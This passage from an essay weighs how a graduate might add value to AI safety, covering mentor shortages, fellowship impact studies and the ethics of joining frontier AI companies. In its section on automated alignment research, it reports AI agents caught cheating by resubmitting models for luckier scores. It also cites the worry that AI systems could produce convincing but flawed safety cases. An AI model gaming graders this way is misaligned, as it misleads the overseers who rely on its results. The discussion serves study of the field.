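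That comparison assumes the mentor comes from outside the field. If she already works in it and gives up half her own research to supervise four people, you have to subtract the research she no longer does. Hiring an experienced manager from an ordinary software company would not reduce the field's research, though she would need time to learn the subject.

The number of places can also grow as juniors become mentors. If one junior in twenty does so each year, the field gains 20 mentors and 80 new places, so it grows by 20% a year. Faster growth can't last long unless mentors come from elsewhere, juniors become mentors sooner or each mentor takes more juniors. If one junior in ten becomes a mentor each year, the field can grow by 40% a year. A junior who takes a place has some extra value as a possible future mentor, but this value is lost if the work she learns from disappears.

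Teichman's interviews about the shortage of senior researchers suggest that part of AI safety resembles this field. But some of the fellowships that Zurek looked at have spare places, and a suitable applicant to one of those increases the number of people in AI safety by one. A headcount doesn't distinguish between these cases, so our graduate learns more from asking who would supervise her, and whether that person would otherwise have supervised someone else, than from any estimate of the field's size.

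### When the field is too small to work properly

In some fields, each new person adds more than the one before. For example, a small country that wants to test AI systems before its hospitals use them might need a machine-learning engineer, a security specialist, a doctor, a lawyer and someone who can persuade the health ministry to act on the results. It can do almost nothing with only four of them, so the fifth makes the whole project possible.

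Joining early is a gamble when a project needs five people to produce anything. If three people have joined and there is a 40% chance that a fifth will follow the fourth, the fourth person's expected contribution is 40% of the project's value. If the chance is 2%, she would probably do better elsewhere, even though the field isn't crowded. Unlike in the logarithmic model, having very few people in the field can therefore make joining less valuable.

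Collaboration can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Someone who joins a group of 10 has 10 possible collaborators, while someone who joins a group of 100 has 100. If useful ideas mostly come from people working in pairs, each newcomer adds more as the group grows, at least until its members can no longer keep up with one another.

A reply to McAleese's post tried to estimate how many people a problem like AI safety needs from the size of earlier projects. It put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, the ITER fusion experiment at about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine at about 2,000 researchers, with another 3,000 people on manufacturing and logistics. It concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. If 80,000 Hours is right that a few thousand people already work on the risks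 from AI, the field may have reached that size.

This evidence is thin. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, and the examples in the same reply ranged from one person, for Newton's law of gravitation, to about 400,000, for the Apollo programme. People also tend to remember large projects that worked or at least kept going. Most of those projects had a single goal and a common plan, whereas the technical organisations on McAleese's list average nine people each and choose their own research. A few thousand people organised this way might still be too few for anything that requires a big coordinated effort, and also more than the available supervisors can take on.

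### When AI systems do part of the research

A headcount works as a measure of neglectedness only if people do most of the work and the number of people changes slowly. Both conditions are now uncertain. An AI company could move 100 engineers to safety work within weeks, which would enlarge the technical field, as McAleese counts it, by a sixth. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research.

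The people building AI agents to do alignment research say they are responding to a shortage of researchers. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers were the bottleneck in alignment, with "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team at this, though according to its headline the results vanished in production.

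A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in existing models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The later version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

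Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a way of retraining a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submitted the result for scoring. It then tried again, with access to what the other copies had found. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance on three to five public tests. The experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the copies to see whether the improvements carried over.

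For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on the hidden test. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The experimenters caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and earned $150 an hour. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

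The agents had an advantage because they could see their scores and improve their methods, while the people submitted one idea and never learned how it did. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed some of these failures. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which overstates how good it is because some of the highest scores will be lucky. Chen and colleagues give these reasons for not treating this as a direct comparison.

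Anthropic makes the same point about iteration in its summary, but one of the charts could mislead a casual reader. The chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers' proposals, averaged across six people, closed 20%. In the text, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

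The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. These figures exclude the graphics processors and the work of building and checking the tests. An employer with a well-defined problem and a good test for it can now use agents cheaply instead of hiring someone to try out variations.

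That is bad news for juniors who hoped to start with this kind of work, and it could also reduce the number of places for them. If each of the 100 mentors in the earlier example finds that directing agents takes as much time as supervising two juniors and produces more, they will cut their juniors from four to two. The field will then have 200 places for juniors instead of 400, even though it is doing more research. If one junior in twenty still becomes a mentor each year, the field will also gain only 10 new mentors a year instead of 20.

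The same change could make people with good judgement more valuable. A project might take ten weeks, with six spent running experiments and four spent deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If agents run the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, and four of those are still spent on the decisions.

| | Without agents | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the project | 10 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
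| Extra output from someone who halves the experimental time | 43% | 7% |
| Extra output from someone who halves the deciding and checking time | 25% | 77% |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking will be the hard part, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks for which no test can settle whether the work is right. Even without trying to sabotage anything, AI systems could produce a convincing safety case with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident in a dangerous system. On this view, a person who can find such mistakes becomes more valuable as AI systems produce more research.

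But the August study also gives a reason to define "judgement" narrowly. Chen and colleagues ran 30 further trials in which the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so experienced people's starting ideas didn't help, at least on problems with good tests. However, both sets of agents had read the same human research beforehand, and on sycophancy 98% of the methods built on one published technique. When the experimenters removed the initial literature review from a sycophancy trial, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this was a single run. People who open up new lines of research may therefore still greatly affect what the agents can do later.

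Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. If the field develops that way, a newcomer will learn even less from the number of people who work on "AI safety" than she does now. Many agents could be working on known failures that have public tests, while only three people might be working on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Our graduate should ask the nonprofit which kind of work it wants her to do. If she would mostly be raising scores on existing tests, she could be competing with agents that cost $4 an hour by the end of her first month. If she would be designing the tests, or finding out whether a high score means anything, the agents probably make her more useful.

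### What would settle the question

Someone could repeat the same census every year. It would need fixed rules for counting academics, company staff and people who split their time, and a separate total for support staff, so that a change in definition isn't mistaken for growth. It should also record how many juniors each supervisor has, how many funded posts are empty and how much each organisation spends on running AI agents. Those figures would show whether the field has too few places or too few people to fill them, which a total of 1,100 or 3,000 can't show.

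To learn what the extra people achieve, which a census wouldn't show, researchers could follow everyone who tries to enter the field in a given year, including those who never find a post, and see what they have done three years later. If the logarithmic rule is right, the average entrant should add about half as much once the field has doubled. If supervision is the limit, those who find posts may achieve as much as before while a growing share find none, which a study of only the successful entrants would miss. If the field had been below critical mass, later entrants should achieve more than earlier ones did.

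In a study of people entering the field, the choice of measure would matter as much as the choice of whom to follow. The best questions would be whether other researchers used the entrant's work, whether a company or government changed anything because of it, and whether the entrant now supervises other people. Counting papers would be easier but less useful, because more authors will nearly always write more papers, and AI agents can now write up their own methods.

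Later entrants will also have better AI tools, so a rise in their output wouldn't prove that the field benefits from being larger. Comparing organisations within the same year would partly avoid this problem. If a group with money and good applicants takes on four juniors soon after a senior researcher arrives, and similar groups without a new senior researcher take on none, a shortage of supervisors was probably limiting its hiring. Employers already have most of the records needed for this comparison.

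## What recruits would have done otherwise

A training programme adds to the field's workforce only if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Most people who apply to an AI safety fellowship are already interested in AI safety, and some of them would have found jobs in it without help.

Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people, and 80 of them are working in AI safety two years later. If 60 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship added 20 people, but if 78 would have, it added only two. The placement rate is 80% in both cases, so you can't use it to measure how many people the fellowship added.

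### Why committed applicants make a programme look good

That fellowship can be compared with a hypothetical course for experienced software engineers who have hardly thought about AI risk. Only 40 of its 100 students enter the field, but just ten would have done so without the course.

| | In the field afterwards | Would have entered anyway | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fellowship for committed applicants | 80 | 60 | 20 |
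| Course for newcomers | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A funder who chose by placement rate would pick the fellowship, although the course adds more people. The fellowship could also raise its rate by admitting more people who would have entered the field anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes the similar point that fellows who care less about the mission may be less likely to stay in AI safety, but a programme has more room to change what they do. Programmes should look for people who could be persuaded to enter the field, not simply those who are indifferent to the mission, since someone who would never enter it, with or without a course, adds nothing.

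A programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, which a placement rate doesn't measure either. If the fellowship gets its 60 committed fellows into the field a year earlier, the field gains 60 years of work, as much as the 20 extra people do in three years.

### What the programmes report

In its advert for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations. The 80% apparently covers people who attended before 2025. MATS now reports 75%, but that figure includes the 2025 fellows, who have had less time to find a job, so its results haven't necessarily got worse. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covered more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and also found that around 80% were still in the field. Clay called the result preliminary and was looking for people to help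 him study the counterfactual. About a fifth of the alumni had done more than one fellowship, so several programmes could count the same career as a success.

MATS asked about the counterfactual in its 2024 alumni study, which 46% of alumni answered. Of those who answered about a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak claim, because someone who was 90% sure of publishing anyway could honestly choose it. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have kept trying to get into the field if MATS had rejected them.

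MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 answers. It doesn't give a response rate, but it had trained 446 fellows by the time of its summer 2026 advert, so perhaps 30% replied. According to an analysis of the answers, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results are an upper bound on MATS's impact. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add something to the field, while a stronger CV can save an employer time but may otherwise only decide which of two good applicants gets a job.

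BlueDot Impact has more useful evidence because it knew what its students had planned beforehand. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that it admitted 342 people in 2022, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later looked everyone up online and sent a survey in January 2024, though it doesn't say how many people replied. It concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full time.

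Of the 105 people who had entered AI safety since the course began, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in it. BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't have entered without the course, though its conclusion attributes all 20 to the course. The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total, so the cost per recruit depends heavily on which recruits you credit to the course.

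| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone now in the field | 123 | £1,220 |
| Everyone who entered after admission | 105 | £1,430 |
| Only those with no earlier interest | 20 | £7,520 |

The true number could be above or below 20. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 got many people interested in AI, so some of the 20 might have entered the field without a course. But many people plan a career in AI safety and never get a job in it, so some of the 85 might not have found one without BlueDot's help. BlueDot says it helped the 85 find useful roles sooner but doesn't estimate how much sooner. It now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without explaining what counts as impactful or how many would have found such roles anyway.

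80,000 Hours has tried to measure changes in career plans instead of placements. In a survey (80,000 Hours, 2014), it asked people whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and told them to be "brutally honest". Sixty-six said yes and 139 said no. Staff then compared what people had intended before and after, and admitted that their judgements were liable to bias. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) combined the survey with coaching records and other sources, and counted 107 significant changes by the end of 2013. It counted a change as significant if someone's plans had shifted by 20% and 80,000 Hours could plausibly take the credit.

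*We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) reports that 85 of the 218 respondents (39%) to 80,000 Hours' next survey said it had changed their plans. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey on its newsletter, blog and social media, and offered one respondent a $200 prize. People whose plans it had changed were probably still more likely to answer than people who had read one article and forgotten about it, so the 39% figure isn't representative of its readers.

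In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours used a stricter test, counting people who had taken a different job or course of study and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. It counted 266 people. The expected number who wouldn't have made the change otherwise is about 80 if the chance was 30% for each person, and about 240 if it was 90%. In a summary of the survey, 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their plans.

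In its latest review, which covers 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives no new total for changed plans. It knows of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, but some of them would have seen the same adverts elsewhere. It suspects the true number of placements is up to three times higher, because many people never report back. Outsiders can't check most of its impact data. 80,000 Hours says it can't share them because they include personal details or other organisations' private analyses.

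### Asking the recruits

Nearly all this evidence relies on people's own accounts of what they would have done otherwise. Someone who now works in AI safety may find it hard to remember how undecided she was three years ago, or to judge whether she would have read the same arguments somewhere else. She may give a programme too much credit out of gratitude, or too little because most people like to think they made their own decisions.

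The programme also has an interest in the answer. Its staff write the questions, decide which answers count as a change and use the total to raise money. Even if they do all of this honestly, the total can be too high.

MATS once asked scholars how much their technical skills had improved compared with a "counterfactual summer", and the average answer was 7.2 out of 10. This is hard to interpret, since none of them had experienced the other summer. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they might have done that winter instead, and let them choose several answers. People probably know this fairly well, but a student who would have spent the winter at university might still have joined the field the following year.

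It would help for a fellowship to ask every applicant, before it makes any decisions, how likely they are to be working in AI safety in 18 months if it turns them down. It could then check what happened to the people it rejected. If they had put their chances at 30% on average and half of them were working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship should be sceptical when its own alumni say they would never have entered the field without it.

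### Asking mentors, employers and evaluators

Mentors have seen many people enter the field, so they may be better than a fellow at guessing how she would have done without help. But they chose their fellows and spent months teaching them, and few people like to conclude that they wasted their time. Some are also alumni. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded and runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. He is in a good position to know, but he is also a MATS alumnus and mentor, and MATS chose to quote him in an advert.

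Employers know who else was available for a job, which recruits and mentors usually don't. 80,000 Hours sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates. Its latest review reports 15 cases in the first half of 2025 in which someone took a role that probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. Its evidence is that the employer wasn't already considering these people and they hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that they wouldn't otherwise have got those jobs, but it doesn't show that the jobs would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired somebody else.

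An outside evaluator can avoid some of these problems. For Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, researchers looked up the careers of 101 attendees from three rounds of the camp, a part-time research programme, instead of relying on whoever answered a survey. They identified those who had become more involved in AI safety, but still had to guess which of them would have succeeded anyway. The camp's organisers had also commissioned the work, and Holton and Yagudin disclose in the report that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and that the directors and organisers commented on a draft.

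### Letting chance decide

The most reliable way to find out what a programme changes is to offer places at random and compare the people who got one with those who didn't. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally committed and talented at the start, so any later difference probably comes from the programme.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, studied two of its services by comparing applicants it accepted with those it turned away. It offered a one-hour advice call to 68 of 134 applicants and a nine-week online course to 161 of 321. It published its plans for both studies in advance and asked all applicants what had changed six months after they applied. People offered the call were about 10 percentage points more likely than those turned away to say they had found a new role that could help them have an impact for animals. People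 offered the course were about 20 percentage points more likely to report small changes to their long-term career plans.

These results are much weaker than they look, because many people never answered the second survey, and more of them were in the groups that got nothing. Suppose a service has no effect, and 30 of the 100 people in each group find a relevant job. In the group that got the service, 27 of those 30 reply because they are keen to share their good news, but only 33 of the other 70 do, so 45% of respondents have found jobs. In the other group, half the people reply, whether or not they found jobs, so the figure is 30%. The service therefore seems to have raised the rate by 15 percentage points.

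Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of a similar size, but none was statistically significant. The trials were small. Even if everyone in the trial of advice calls had answered, a rise from 20% to 30% would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which didn't depend on survey responses. It thought these results were promising, but acknowledged that most people would need longer to change jobs. A commenter who had advised on the studies wasn't confident that either service had any effect, and suggested paying people a large reward to answer the survey, or having someone rate their LinkedIn profiles without knowing which group they were in.

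An AI safety fellowship would find it harder to admit people at random. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, and a mentor who has found an outstanding applicant won't want to lose her in a draw. But the fellowship could, for example, admit its 80 favourite applicants as usual, then fill the last 40 places by lottery from the next 80. If it can't reliably tell the applicants in the lottery apart, it loses very little, and applicants who know the rules in advance have less reason to feel cheated.

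### Comparing people on either side of the line

Fellowships turn away most applicants and know which ones came close. Without running a lottery, they could compare past applicants they barely accepted with those they narrowly rejected, and see how many in each group now work in AI safety.

MATS seems well placed to do this. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Application scores helped narrow them to around 600, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them. About 120 got offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. Those 63 are the obvious comparison group, as long as anyone later admitted from the waiting list is still counted among them.

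The comparison is fair only if people just above and below the admission cutoff are similar. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that they are, and concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". In three earlier rounds, application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. The programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors might still notice something that the scores don't measure, in which case the people they chose would do a little better even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

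Other biases would make the fellowship look less useful than it is. Many rejected applicants will reapply or do another fellowship. If 80% of those MATS accepted and 70% of those it rejected end up in the field, some of the 70% may owe their jobs to a different programme. The comparison would measure what MATS adds when other fellowships are available. Someone deciding whether to fund MATS needs to know this, but it doesn't measure what fellowships achieve altogether.

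A funder could use a study of borderline applicants to decide whether to pay for ten more places in a fellowship, because the extra places would go to people near the admission cutoff. Someone who runs a fellowship might reasonably object that the study would miss most of the value if three outstanding people in each round do more good than everyone else combined. However, outstanding people are also the most likely to enter the field without help.

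A single round also has too few people to measure the effect precisely. With 60 people in each group, a difference between 80% and 60% would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be 5 points or 35. With 300 in each group, the margin would fall to about 7 points. To reach that size, several fellowships would have to combine their records, or one would have to combine many rounds.

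The fellowships could begin with rounds decided at least 18 months ago. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in could look up what each of them does now. The fellowships should get applicants' consent or have another legal basis for using the data, and should publish their definition of success before anyone sees the results. None of the organisations discussed here seems to have published a comparison like this, though it would cost far less than running another round.

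Even a well-run comparison, or a lottery, could greatly overstate what a programme adds to the field. Suppose two equally good people apply for one fellowship place, and later for the same job. The one who did the fellowship gets the job because she has a mentor's reference, and the other goes back to ordinary software work. The study would count one extra researcher as the fellowship's effect, although one of the two would have got the job anyway. To find out how often this happens, researchers would also have to ask employers, at the time of each hire, who came second and whether they would have hired that person instead.

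## Whether joining can do harm

Even a recruit who would otherwise have stayed out of the field could make things worse by joining it. The risk is greatest at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which also employ many people who work on AI safety. Suppose one of these companies offers our graduate a fourth job. She thinks the company may be building something dangerous. But if she turns the job down, the company will hire someone else, who may worry less about the danger.

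### The harm that would happen anyway

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 imagined a chemist called George. Someone offers George a job in chemical weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist, who will do more to develop the weapons. If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thought George's moral commitments gave him a strong reason not to.

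MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, but denies that most controversial jobs are like George's. In his paper on earning to give, he also claims that it is often better to earn money for charity in a morally controversial career than to earn less in a harmless one. This time Sophie is considering an engineering job at a petrochemical company. The company's emissions harm everyone slightly, but another engineer would cause about as much harm in the same job and probably give little of the salary away. So if Sophie takes the job, her donations help people and nobody is worse off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people understood this, they would all ask her to take it.

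His argument requires that Sophie do no more harm than the other engineer would. In many jobs she would change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat affects different people than her replacement would. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable if the harm is an unintended side effect. If she does less harm than her replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train towards fewer people. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do far more good than her work does harm. Similarly, saving 101 civilians wouldn't justify a bombing raid that kills 100 others.

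MacAskill gives the real-life example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately mismanaged the munitions factories he ran for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill says integrity doesn't rule out these careers for many graduates, because they have no deep commitments against them, and that some commitments rest on a mistake. A campaigner may hate oil companies only because they damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by working for one and donating, her integrity would give her no reason to refuse. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

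These cases are a poor guide to working at an AI company. Schindler limited the harm by doing his job badly, whereas the company would choose our graduate because she is better than the other applicants. If the job is harmful, she will probably do more harm than another applicant would. Sophie's good deeds are also separate from her employer's business. If our graduate makes AI models follow instructions more reliably, the same work could make them both safer and easier to sell.

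### Whether any job is off limits

*If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post on the practical ethics blog of the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, objects that the replaceability argument has no moral limit, because someone equally qualified will usually be willing to do even a terrible job. MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or drug dealer, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to pursue one and partly because doing so would give philanthropy a bad name. The post replies that Pablo Escobar built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a national hero. Some people in Mexico and Colombia admire drug dealers, while bankers lost much of their good reputation after 2008, so neither reason clearly distinguishes banking from drug dealing.

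The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a better distinction in the comments. Hit men violate people's rights directly, while bankers who obey the law cause harm only indirectly, if at all, and he thought replaceability could count as a defence only for indirect harm. The blogger answered with an example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a tenth of a lethal dose of poison. No single dose would have killed him, but all ten men have a reprehensible job. The blogger thought the foreseeability of the harm might matter more. By that test, staff at AI companies have a weaker excuse than most, because many of them have publicly predicted the danger.

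The post also points out that a banker can easily count the lives her donations save, but not the lives her work damages. She shares responsibility for the damage with her colleagues, so it troubles her less. Similarly, a safety researcher at an AI company can list the papers she has written, but nobody can tell her how much sooner a dangerous system will arrive because of them.

In the 2015 article that played down replaceability, 80,000 Hours added that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone even if somebody else is about to do it. If a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim first. A harmful job could also damage your character and reputation, or encourage other people to take similar jobs.

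### How replaceability changes the expected value

Suppose the job at the AI company would do 100 units of good if it went well and 300 units of harm if it went badly. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value of the work is

100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*

The third column of the table assumes that the runner-up would do 90% as much good if the job went well and 90% as much harm if it went badly. The last column adds 10 units for donations that the runner-up wouldn't make.

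| Chance of harm | Nobody else would do the work | Runner-up would do 90% of it | The same, plus donations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 16 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 30% | −20 | −2 | 8 |

A 10% chance of harm removes 40% of the job's expected value, and a chance above 25% makes the job harmful on average. The runner-up's availability divides every figure by ten, but doesn't make a harmful job good. In the last row, the donations make the total positive, but only because replaceability has already made the harm small. If nobody else would do the work, the same donations would leave the total at −10. MacAskill's argument works this way for Sophie.

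The good and the harm may not be equally replaceable, though. At a 30% chance of harm, the job has 70 units of expected good and 90 of expected harm. If the runner-up cares little about safety, he might do half of the good and 90% of the harm. Our graduate would then add 35 − 9 = 26 units by taking the job instead. But suppose she were a well-known critic of AI companies, and her presence reassured regulators in a way few other people's would. The runner-up could still run her experiments, so he might do 90% of the good but only half of the harm, and she would add 7 − 45 = −38 units.

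*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) calls the replaceability defence fairly weak. A job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. Recruiters for AI safety use the same argument about safety researchers, so they should find it hard to dismiss.

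An anonymous adviser quoted in the guide defends temporary work on AI capabilities differently. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge that group by only a six-thousandth. The adviser thought what she learned could help safety much more than her work sped up AI. This reverses the neglectedness argument, since one more person does less harm in a crowded field. But most of those authors don't work on the largest models. If 300 people did the research that mattered most for the speed of progress, one more would add a three-hundredth, or 20 times as much. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

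### Safety work inside the companies

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at these companies are among the best for reducing the risks from AI and others might be extremely harmful. It favours research on AI safety, some work on governance, and protecting models from theft. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and making models more capable, unless you trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

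A safety researcher inside a company may have access to better models, more computing power and colleagues who know how the systems work. Some jobs hardly exist outside these companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Only Anthropic can decide what to train Claude to do, although outsiders can criticise how it behaves.

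Good practices can also spread. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy on when it would be safe to develop more powerful models influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But such influence doesn't show that any of the policies made AI safer.

The main argument against joining is that safety work can speed up AI. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree about which research does.

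Faster progress isn't always harmful either. If companies delay while computing power keeps growing, they might later make faster and more dangerous progress. An unusually careful company could also do good by staying ahead of reckless ones. Both arguments are speculative, and a company's own staff have an obvious reason to believe the second.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post that advises against joining, argues that no leading company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. One more researcher probably won't change that, and if the company learns something important about alignment, a contract might prevent her from sharing it elsewhere. This objection applies even if her work does nothing to speed up AI.

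Companies can also pressure people to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry, but outsiders can't treat the silence of people who left before then as evidence that they were satisfied.

Money and friends can influence people without any contract. 80,000 Hours warns that staff may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, or stay too long because the pay is good. It has also heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who had applied to work on safety. MacAskill proposed that people who earn to give protect themselves against similar temptations by announcing their plans publicly or signing a deed that obliges them to donate. A deed can't protect a safety researcher in the same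 way, because it can't oblige her to stay concerned about AI.

In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours now tells people at these companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its first example is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won commitments from it. The other two are Jade Leung, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a research group that forecasts the future of AI. Both did this work after leaving OpenAI, so their cases are better evidence for gaining experience at a company than for changing it from within.

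80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The dispute over the job board

In mid-2024, a critic publicly asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of very powerful AI. According to the critic, it provided far less and then disbanded the team. The critic accepted that a few people might reasonably work there, but thought they would need strong political skills and detailed knowledge of the company, so a job board shouldn't send people there.

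Conor Barnes, who manages the board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he said the board recommended particular roles, not organisations. After that spring's news about OpenAI, he had restricted the company's listings to information security and work directly on safety. He argued that even a reckless company should stop others from stealing its models.

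Several people replied that readers would see a listing as an endorsement, whatever the small print said. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. One person also asked what difference the listing made, since OpenAI is so famous that anyone capable of improving its safety would presumably have heard of it already. If so, the listing would mainly attract people who knew less about the company and trusted 80,000 Hours to have checked it. This is a good use of counterfactual reasoning, but it goes too far, because someone can know about a company without knowing that it has a suitable vacancy.

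The two sides also disagreed about what the jobs involved. Barnes relied mainly on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be outright lies. One critic was 55% confident that a typical OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with existential safety, and about 25% confident that it did more good than harm. If the remaining 75% is the chance of harm, the good outcome has to be more than three times as large as the bad one for the job to be worth taking.

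Barnes later changed the board's disclaimers, and 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI. Earlier that year, a staff member had defended listing some roles outside safety, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. 80,000 Hours now labels its listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "AI safety, policy & security roles only". It lists 95 roles at the three companies, compared with 11 at Apollo Research and five at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

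These choices have become more important as the board has narrowed. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. It said about 88% of the board's users already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. If 80,000 Hours is wrong about which of those jobs are beneficial, it will now steer more experienced people towards harmful ones.

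### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared the pressure to win would force companies to cut corners. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry.

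LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the replaceability defence applied to a whole company. Like Parfit's two shooters, several companies could each truthfully say that the others would build the technology without them, and still cause a disaster together. They could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down. Coxon called for more coordination and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary.

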